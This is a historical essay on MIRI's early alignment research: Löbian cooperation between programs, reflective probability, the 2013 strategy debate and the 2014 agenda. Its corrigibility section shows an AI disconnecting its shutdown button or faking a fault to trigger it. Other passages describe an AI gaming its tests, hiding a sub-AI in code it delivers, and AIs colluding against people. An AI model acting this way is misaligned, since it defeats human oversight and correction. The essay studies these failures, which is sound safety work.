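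In the full proof, a candidate assigns a probability to every sentence in the language. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some candidate is one of its own allowed answers if three conditions hold: each candidate has at least one allowed answer, any mixture of two allowed answers for a candidate is also allowed, and the graph pairing candidates with their allowed answers includes all its limit points. The authors checked that these conditions hold.

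### What the result does not give an AI

Kakutani's theorem shows that a solution exists but does not provide a way to calculate it, so *Definability of Truth* describes probabilities that no one could program into an AI. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains that no computable method can assign fully coherent probabilities to all these sentences, because such probabilities represent what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. A program can at best produce increasingly close approximations, the approach that logical induction later took.

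An early reader was also dissatisfied that the authors hadn't shown how to define their probabilities within the language itself. Tarski's theorem rules this out for some kinds of probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses a standard kind that fixes the meaning of arithmetic in advance and so gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Defining such a function in arithmetic would amount to defining truth. Christiano's probabilities only have to give 1 to what the theory proves, so this argument doesn't rule out defining them. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later proposed a definable version.

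A more serious limit for self-modifying AI is that the system can't fully endorse the principle it obeys. If it gave probability 1 to the general statement that its probabilities satisfy the reflection principle, a contradiction would follow. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, presents the stronger result that the system can't give any positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and a version of the principle stated inside the system. This is a problem for the agent that ran the nuclear reactor, which needed a general reason to trust its successor before knowing what the successor would conclude.

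Gary Drescher, who wrote about decision theory and later attended the September workshop, found that an agent could satisfy the principle and still choose badly. Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. The principle then puts no useful limit on what the agent expects if it takes the $10. It may expect to get nothing and therefore take the $5, as in the 5-and-10 problem. Fallenstein had run into similar cases and concluded that applying the principle to decisions would require new ideas.

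The result was an advance on a precise question in logic, but its use for a safe AI was still a hope. The authors did not claim to have solved the Löbian obstacle. MIRI (2013) said in March that a similar approach might get round it, but that nobody had explored this yet. Yudkowsky wanted a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it before he would consider the obstacle overcome.

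### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician from Madison, led the April workshop's work on cooperation between programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of the game in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. For example, each player might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (betray each other). If only one defects, it would get 3 points and the other would get 0.

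The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor is a program that reads your code. Economists had known since the 1980s that a program could cooperate safely by checking whether its opponent's code was identical to its own. But if a programmer adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other. Running the opponent's program to see what it does seems more flexible, but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

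FairBot looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if ordinary arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise it defects.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that ignores its input and always defects. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates, but arithmetic proves in a line or two that it doesn't. If arithmetic is consistent, it can't also prove the opposite, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. Each program gets 1 point. More generally, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

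When FairBot meets another FairBot, each program's choice depends on whether arithmetic proves that the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code. Löb's theorem, which is also the obstacle to trusting a successor, implies that both programs cooperate. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does, and write □ for "arithmetic proves that".

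1. By the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. From these two lines, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

Each program can find this proof, so both cooperate and get 2 points. Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the decision-theory discussions, first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If each program cooperated by default and defected only after proving that the other would defect, both would defect, by the same four-line argument.

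The proof depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Even two that use somewhat different formal systems can cooperate. A real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but according to Barasz and colleagues, the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues argued against seeing this as decent behaviour, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet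 nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

PrudentBot is their improvement. It cooperates only if its opponent passes two checks:

- Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- Arithmetic, together with the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails the check on how it treats DefectBot. FairBot passes only because of the extra axiom. It defects against DefectBot when arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Once FairBot passes, whether it and PrudentBot cooperate is circular in the same way as before, and Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. Two PrudentBots also cooperate.

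With the payoffs above, the program in each row scores as follows.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but this depends on the choice of opponents. The paper describes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. For any two programs of this type that ever behave differently, there is an opponent that cooperates with one and defects against the other. The authors could not find a useful definition of the best program and listed this as an open problem. They also asked what happens with probabilities in place of proofs,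 or when three programs have to divide a prize by majority vote.

These questions do well on most of the four tests. Two of the authors had written a computer program to check the results, and anyone could define a new agent and work out how it would play. The exception is the search for the best program, where people might not recognise a solution because the definition is missing.

The connection to safe AI is weaker. Barasz and colleagues answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Real agents can't count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They claimed only to have shown that a more advanced decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

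The theorems also do not specify what the payoffs should be. PrudentBot exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally, unless its own payoffs include that party's welfare. Two AIs with bad goals could use the same reasoning to cooperate against people. The paper contributes to Friendly AI mainly through decision theory. Yudkowsky had argued that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a calculation that others can model, and the paper precisely defined agents that gained by behaving in much that way.

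### Reception by mathematicians and computer scientists

The result about truth quickly attracted attention. The mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft on his blog and came to the December workshop. Christiano presented the work at Harvard in October 2013, in a series of logic talks. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) links to the video.

Readers also found mistakes. One noticed that the main theorem, as printed, covered only sentences without the new symbol P, which made it trivial. The proof did cover the other sentences, and the authors corrected the text. Readers of Soares's walkthrough could not derive from the printed axioms that "p and q" is as probable as "q and p", and they suggested a small change that fixed this. None of these mistakes invalidated the result.

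Philosophers had already studied how to assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. Hannes Leitgeb, who had developed formal systems for this, visited one of the 2013 workshops on its opening day. Catrin Campbell-Moore, then at Munich, attended the Oxford workshop in November. Her paper *How to express self-referential probability* drops the requirement that every sentence have a single probability, so for some sentences one can assert only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) continued this research with new axioms. Outside universities, a volunteer who ran a workshop in Seattle explored the sentence "This sentence is probably true" in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* in August 2014, when *Definability of Truth* was still a preprint.

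The work on cooperation reached academic venues more easily. A version with LaVictoire as first author appeared at a workshop of the 2014 AAAI conference, a major AI meeting. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, who had been at the July workshop, worked out the case of programs with limited time to search for proofs. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version in 2019.

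Other researchers found that cooperation of this kind doesn't require Löb's theorem. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares FairBot with several alternatives. One of them cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the answer. When two such programs play each other, the chain of programs running each other ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate without searching for proofs.

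Muehlhauser was only partly satisfied with the response. The workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and most participants were under 30 and had few publications. Perhaps the most common complaint from the leading researchers he wanted to recruit was that the institute's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding. He had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, so he thought people could study many of them as ordinary mathematics or computer science. But he warned that someone who did so without thinking about Friendly AI could spend all day on a neighbouring question of no value to Friendly AI.

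## The 2013 dispute over relevance and the technical agenda of December 2014

In 2010, critics complained that the institute offered no problems to start on. By 2013 it had several, but critics suspected that they were of little value, and the argument turned to whether solving them would help with the kind of AI that people were likely to build.

### Fox and Sotala on the race to build AGI

In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala posted "Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan" on LessWrong. As they understood the plan, the institute would develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI, then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built any AGI. They accepted that the institute led in Friendly AI theory, since hardly anyone else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI. One likely competitor was OpenCog, an open-source project that combines many imperfect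 methods in one large, messy system. A team that can use whatever works will probably finish before one that must first prove its design safe.

Fox and Sotala therefore wanted some effort to go into safety measures for messy systems. They compared a plan that has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with one that has a 40% chance of producing a measure that is 40% reliable. The first gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and the second 16% (0.4 × 0.4). They made these figures up, so the comparison shows only that an imperfect measure can offer the better chance of a good outcome. They also pointed out that even a design backed by a proof would need shortcuts to run on a real computer, and that the proof might not cover them, in which case the institute's own AI would need the same imperfect safety measures as everyone else's.

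Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many safety ideas that he knew would not work, though their inventors gave them a 40% chance. Someone content with a rough estimate won't look closely enough to notice a small risk that recurs each time an AI rewrites itself. This is a good reason to distrust the 40% estimate, but it doesn't address the problem of a competitor finishing first, because a sound theory can't protect anyone from an AI whose builders didn't use it.

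### The strategy conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. The institute posted an account in January 2014. Karnofsky began by saying that he often agreed with Amodei and Steinhardt that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why.

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky answers that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so the institute would. It would gather people who could map all the theoretical problems "between here and there" and find the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start, though not necessarily at the institute.

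Muehlhauser moved the institute from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013 for several reasons. Nobody else was going to do the technical work, and it attracted more capable people and more interest from academics. He also thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design the systems. For example, an AI that is almost Friendly might do something worse than turn the world into paperclips, and he wanted to know how common such near misses were.

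Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute meant to build its own AI or to produce research for everyone, whether its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was recruiting the right people. Steinhardt disagreed with the institute on several points. He did not accept that AI researchers generally considered reflection, an AI's reasoning about itself, an important problem, and he doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in a project they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least research, but somebody would have to persuade the builders early.

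Amodei asked whether the institute would put a vision program into a Friendly AI if Google released one in 10 or 20 years that was as good as the human visual cortex but had learned from data in a way nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to do so if the learning method was well understood, because the program would only form beliefs. He was nervous about the parts that choose actions, and most of all about those that change the AI's own code. He thought a Friendly design would leave many places where programmers could use any method they liked, but he doubted that anyone could add such a design to a finished AI.

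This narrows the disagreement considerably. The institute did not require proofs about every component, so opaque vision programs were no objection to its research, though an AI that learned its goals and plans in the same opaque way would be one.

### Whether testing could replace theory

Steinhardt preferred statistical guarantees to formal proof. Yudkowsky accepted that if you draw a thousand times from a well-mixed barrel without a failure, you can be fairly confident about the next draw. But he argued that an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that passes 10,000 tests because it can only make people smile by making them happy. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces.

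Amodei and Steinhardt found this AI implausible. They thought it would need a detailed model of human happiness to make people smile, and they couldn't see why anyone would combine such a model with such a crude goal. Yudkowsky said the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile, and that the programmers were mistaken. They knew only how it had behaved so far, and had misjudged its goal.

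He expected errors in an AI's values to survive when errors in its beliefs would not. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon make a failed prediction and can correct itself. But if 10% of its utility function is wrong, no observation will reveal the error because, as he put it, "reality doesn't bite back". Steinhardt agreed that information about the world can't by itself determine what an AI should value.

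Steinhardt also agreed that the rule by which an AI learns its values was a real problem, but expected companies to have good reasons to solve it before anyone built a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt knew of nobody, then mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer which goals would explain the driving, such as staying on smooth road and avoiding slippery patches. Yudkowsky pointed out that the programmers had already sorted the road into types, and said he would be impressed by a program that formed the idea of slipperiness on its own.

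Karnofsky noticed that everyone had begun to assume that people would one day have to hand an AI a utility function and press "go". He expected people to have many chances to test the AI before that. He said they would have to solve the philosophical problems, but with much better tools. The right laboratory, he said, was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Amodei suggested that an AI might explain each step of a plan and get feedback from people, under limits that kept it from planning around their reactions.

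Yudkowsky wanted a concrete design so that he could show how it would fail. In his own example, people ask an AI for the code for a protein facility to cure malaria. The code includes a small second AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei thought people would catch this because the AI's forecasts with and without the extra component would differ. Yudkowsky answered that they might not differ if someone had limited the forecasts to a year ahead, as somebody might well do for safety. He compared such fixes to a game of whack-a-mole with a hundred moles, because nearly any goal gives a capable AI reasons to gain resources and avoid interference.

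Near the end of this exchange, they nearly agreed on what their disagreement depended on. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's inner workings were easier to make transparent than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky was pessimistic because researchers usually find a method that works before they try to understand it. He had once given Bostrom an invented example for a book chapter, and something very like it later happened. In the example, a bank's neural network turns down applicants with typically black names although the bank has hidden their race from it.

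Yudkowsky was less sure about the direction of the field. He said that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". They then agreed that researchers had come to care more about theoretical justification and transparent internals. Yudkowsky's remark still bears on the question of relevance, because a theorist who thinks opaque learning systems are in decline will worry less about whether results on idealised agents apply to them.

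### Muehlhauser on philosophy, mathematics and engineering

Eight days after the meeting, Muehlhauser defended the approach on MIRI's blog in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), using causation as his example. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others worked out mathematically when data can reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that finds them in seconds.

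Data can show the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose that rain and the use of a sprinkler are unrelated, but wet grass is more common with each. If wet grass caused either of them, rain and sprinkler use would normally be correlated. Since they aren't, wet grass does not cause either one.

Muehlhauser placed the parts of Friendly AI at different points along the same route. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises and the tiling report had turned "toy versions" of two parts of the self-modification problem into mathematics. He stressed that the aim was to learn from the formal versions and that nobody claimed to have solved the philosophical problem. Work on cooperation between programs had gone further. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued informally that rational players should cooperate with others who reason as they do, and the workshop participants seemed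 to have captured most of this idea in theorems and a little of it in code.

Muehlhauser said "seems" because people are much better at turning mathematics into machines than at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something. Solomonoff induction, for example, leaves out cases such as a reasoner that is part of the world it predicts, although it looks universal and some very capable thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of learning from experience. He warned that a similar oversight could be fatal in the first self-improving AGI.

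The essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks a vague problem must stay vague, but a weaker one to Karnofsky, who accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems and disputed only when. On timing, Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline", but he and Karnofsky disagreed about the deadline itself.

### The agenda's three challenges

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the technical agenda on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to what the institute had meant by "Friendly". They divide the work into three challenges:

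- **Reliable agent design:** how to create an agent that will reliably pursue the goals it is given.
- **Error tolerance:** how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers to correct it, since the first version will contain mistakes.
- **Value learning:** how to specify beneficial goals formally.

Under these headings, Soares and Fallenstein state 15 open problems, 14 technical and one philosophical. Eight concern reliable agent design, three error tolerance and four value learning. They put most of the problems under reliability because it offered the most questions that people could make progress on at the time. They did not consider it the most important challenge, and they called a solution to value learning "vital".

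This choice made the agenda usable but also exposed it to the criticism that the institute picked problems for their mathematical tractability rather than their relevance to the danger. The institute answered that the mathematics would be needed whatever goals an AI was given, because an agent that can't reliably pursue any goal won't reliably pursue a good one.

### The problems of reliable agent design

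Two of the eight problems are about an agent's model of the world. One is naturalized induction, which Bensinger had explained using the example of Cai. The agenda divides it into the questions of which possible worlds contain a given agent, which of those worlds count as simple, and how to score the agent's predictions.

The other, ontology identification, resembles the old problem of goals about the external world. Suppose you want to rate an AI by how much diamond it produces, and you define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Somebody then has to find those atoms in the AI's model of the world, which may be an arbitrary computer program with no part labelled "carbon". This is difficult if the program simulates atoms, and harder if it simulates quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects.

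Two further problems come from decision theory. To choose the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But an agent that is a fixed program will take only one of them, and it isn't obvious what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, where an agent that imagines changing only its own move will betray, even though the copy must make the same move.

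They then ask what happens if the other player does the same thing only 98% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier for FairBot, an agent that takes this match into account expects 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96 points from cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 from betraying. The calculation is easy because the 98% is given. The open problem is to work out how one program's choice bears on another's when no such figure is given, for instance because the other program does the same job in a different programming language.

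Two more of the agenda's problems concern logical uncertainty. Its example is a complicated machine that drops a ball on the left or the right. As with the billionth digit of π, you may know everything that determines the answer without having worked it out. You then have to consider that the ball might come out on the left, even if that is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a limited reasoner can handle such impossible possibilities, and which probabilities it should give them before it starts calculating.

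Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no program can approximate it. Muehlhauser traced their result to the institute's July 2013 workshop. None of the other proposals seemed fully satisfactory. Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew which properties to ask for, or which could be satisfied together.

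The last two problems concern how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agenda called the general question Vingean reflection and treated the Löbian obstacle as a special case. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general who runs a whole war. Engineers can check that the drone obeys certain rules, but the general will invent strategies nobody has thought of. They conceded that practical agents will mostly use probabilities rather than proofs. They kept the logical version because people already use formal logic for software that must not fail, such as autopilots, and because similar obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic systems.

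### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

A corrigible agent reasons as if it were incomplete and might contain dangerous flaws, so it lets people correct it. Agents aren't corrigible by default, because an agent with a goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or change the goal. A simple penalty for deception doesn't help much, since the agent would look for tricks that fall just outside the penalty's definition of deception.

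The agenda's small test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should neither prevent the press nor cause it. For example, an AI that runs a factory might get 100 points for meeting its target. There is a 20% chance that its operators will press the button, and the designers must choose how many points to give the AI for shutting down after a press. The effort of interfering with the button takes 5 points off the AI's score.

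- If shutting down is worth 10 points, the AI expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. If it disconnects the button it gets 95, so it disconnects it.
- If shutting down is worth 150, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110. If it fakes a fault to make the operators press the button it gets 145, so it fakes one.
- If shutting down is worth exactly 100, it expects 100 whatever the operators do. Any interference would leave it with 95, so it leaves the button alone.

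The right number changes with what the AI can expect to earn, so if it finds a way to earn 300 points, 100 is too little again. Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, keeps adjusting the number so that the AI always expects to earn the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and Fallenstein called this a partial solution. The factory example shows a gap. If the button's wire corrodes, the AI has no reason to repair it, because the repair takes effort and a working button is worth nothing to the AI.

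The remaining problem under error tolerance is how to give an agent the goal of having little effect on the world. This goal is harder to define than it sounds, because a computer's memory is part of the physical world and anything the agent tells its programmers will change what they do.

Corrigibility gave the institute a better answer to Karnofsky's first objection than it had in 2012. He had expected even a carefully checked utility function to lead to disaster because nobody could correct the AI afterwards. The agenda assumed that the first version would be wrong. But it offered no general solution and acknowledged that nobody had formalised corrigibility beyond toy cases.

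### Learning what people value

The agenda treats values as something an AI has to learn, the way programs learn to recognise cats from pictures. The AI must also be built to act on what its programmers intended, because it could know their intention and still not follow it. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

Suppose an AI's training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, which simple animatronic figures would satisfy. One of the listed problems is how an AI can notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. It should ask whether the figures have to be real people, but not whether there has to be a breeze. Another problem is how to build models with several levels of detail from raw sensor data, so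 that the AI can find people in those models.

A third problem is how to model the person giving the instructions. The agenda calls inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Steinhardt's driving example, "a good start", but the method treats a person as someone who successfully maximises a reward. The agenda calls for a model that can become arbitrarily accurate, that represents the person as a physical part of the world, and that still lets an AI infer the person's preferences.

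The philosophical problem is what to do when you are uncertain about morality. Soares and Fallenstein mentioned Christiano's sketch of how to extrapolate a person's will, but thought most of these questions still belonged to philosophy. The agenda lists no technical problem specific to CEV, which was once the main proposal for what a Friendly AI should do.

### The argument for theory before the systems exist

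Soares and Fallenstein begin their case for theory with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. A search program meant to design an oscillator produced a circuit that used the tracks of its circuit board as a crude radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit gave the right output in the laboratory, but would presumably have failed without those computers nearby. A much more capable system could find stranger shortcuts, so its makers should understand why it works and not only observe that it does.

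The technical agenda of December 2014 divides the necessary understanding of a system into two parts: exactly which problem it is supposed to solve, and why this particular system solves it. The second part has to wait until the system exists, but people can study the first immediately. The agenda uses Shannon's ideal chess player, as Yudkowsky had, to show how much a solution may clarify a problem even if nobody can run it.

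They chose topics that were open to immediate progress, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They left out formal program verification on these grounds, although they considered it crucial. They also looked for research that people can't safely leave to machines. An AI with reasons to manipulate its makers can hardly be trusted to work out how to prevent such manipulation. Even a trustworthy AI needs a well-posed task. You could ask it for better approximations to Bayes's rule, but asking it to "find good ways to update probabilities" would be risky if you had never understood probability.

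This is the institute's best reply to Karnofsky's plan to build helpful tools first and do the theory later. It shows that some understanding must come before delegation, but not how much, or whether that understanding must include decision theory and logical priors.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote only that any work done in advance might prove irrelevant, and that starting early was wiser than leaving all the theory to the last minute. They also admitted that in many fields the application had come before the theory. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda* disagreed with them and doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable in thinking about safety".

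### From the January 2012 list to the agenda

The table compares the main entries of Muehlhauser's January 2012 list with the agenda.

| Entry in January 2012 | Place in the agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether only a transparent AI can be safe | No problem of its own | Dropped |
| Reflective decision theory | Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle | Restated |
| Timeless decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals | Restated |
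| A utility function over the external world | Ontology identification | Restated |
| Ontological shifts | Ontology identification | Kept |
| Choosing a prior | Naturalized induction, logical priors | Restated |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities, logical priors | Kept |
| Approximating perfect Bayesianism | No problem of its own | Dropped |
| Confining an AI | A passing mention of containment | Dropped |
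| Goals that most advanced AIs would share | A premise of the argument | Dropped |
| A utility function from what people want | Operator modelling | Restated |
| Extrapolating human values | A short discussion | Dropped |
| Whose values to extrapolate | A footnote | Dropped |
| Moral uncertainty | Normative uncertainty | Kept |
| Value in an infinite universe | None | Dropped |
| Which problems to leave to an AI | A criterion for choosing topics | Restated |
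| The other strategy entries | None | Dropped |
| None | Corrigibility, utility indifference | New |
| None | Low impact | New |
| None | Multi-level world models, identifying ambiguities | New |

Soares and Fallenstein never cite the January list, so the table alone shows only that the documents are similar. Other evidence supports a connection for some rows. Muehlhauser proposed the open-problems document in June 2012 because people couldn't find the research agenda in his list. His proposal named the non-Cartesian form of Solomonoff induction, Bensinger wrote up that problem for Yudkowsky's series, and the agenda cites Bensinger for naturalized induction. The agenda cites the tiling report for trust in successors, a problem Fallenstein had started working on in 2012 because Yudkowsky had put it first in his Summit talk. It also relies on workshop results for logical priors and for cooperation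 between programs.

The list and the agenda are linked on ontological shifts because both cite de Blanc, but on moral uncertainty they only resemble each other. The agenda refers readers to William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis, and a philosopher could have arrived at the same question without having heard of the institute. The agenda's discussion of value learning draws on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and doesn't cite Dewey's value learners, although they were the list's best example. Corrigibility looks like a response to Karnofsky, but Soares and Fallenstein don't mention him in connection with it.

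The lists therefore influenced the agenda mostly through people and later reports. The problems that can be traced most clearly from the lists to the agenda are also the most mathematical.

### The agenda under the four tests

The agenda does best on the second test, whether there is a first step that a researcher could take. It refers readers to a longer discussion of every problem, often in one of six supporting papers. MIRI lists these papers, one for each main topic, with the agenda and an annotated bibliography. A mathematician who wanted to start work in January 2015 could do so in an afternoon, which multifoliaterose had thought impossible in 2010.

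The agenda does less well at stating problems precisely. The shutdown problem and the Löbian obstacle are both close to mathematical questions. But the question in the corrigibility entry is "what sort of reasoning" can reflect an agent's own flaws, and nobody can prove a theorem about that until someone defines the terms.

The test of a recognisable solution is even harder to meet. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a "satisfactory" set of logical priors but explain that nobody yet knew what would make one satisfactory. In such cases it is much easier to show that a proposal fails, as Sawin and Demski did, than that one succeeds. Soares and Fallenstein seem to have become more cautious about this. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, their revised version of the 2014 report, says that progress looks likely but that it is "less clear" whether the problems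 can be fully solved.

The December 2014 agenda argued at greater length than any earlier list that its problems were relevant to building a safe AI. The revision changed this argument too. In the original, solving the problems would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design, and in the revision "markedly easier". Muehlhauser went further than either in a March 2015 guest post, *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, saying the problems "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned AI. The agenda doesn't establish that they must be. Its case for the eight problems of reliable design depends on the builders understanding an AI's reasoning well enough to compare it with an ideal, but in October 2013 Muehlhauser himself thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a jumble of machine learning and narrow AI methods.

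## What became of the listed problems, 2015 to 2026

The agenda's problems got their first thorough outside review in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give the institute. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, and Karnofsky was its executive director. The institute submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about programs like themselves.

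Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers wrote reviews. The advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher. The institute asked to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey, who had proposed value learners in 2011, worked for Open Philanthropy by then and spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer.

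Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't believe solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning.

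The institute had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence of how much progress it made, but it also means that qualified outsiders couldn't easily recognise a good result, as the third of the four tests requires.

The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs. They implemented a tower of such systems in HOL, a logic that engineers use for computer-checked mathematics. The height of the tower depends on how many very large infinite sets one assumes exist. One application is an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside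 reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One of the advisers thought it looked like the institute's most impressive work but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because real AI systems would mostly use rules of thumb rather than proofs.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the approximation probably won't work either. But he conceded that people most likely won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI they build, and that good probabilistic reasoning probably avoids the Löbian obstacle. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of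 its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. The reviewers had no special knowledge of either question, so their doubts about relevance are less decisive than their judgement of the mathematics.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant mostly because the institute had explained the problem of AI values early and in detail, attracted researchers to a neglected subject, and had new work that might be better. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it might be wrong about the research, since few people were qualified to judge it and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic of its advisers.

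### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

On 6 September 2016, the day the institute announced the grant, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He now considered AI a serious risk. In the longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that in 2012 he had taken the lack of expert support for the institute as a sign that experts knew strong arguments against it, and had guessed that these arguments were about tool AI.

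After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and was surprised when it was well received. None of its critics used his argument about tools. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the experts whose objections he had imagined didn't exist.

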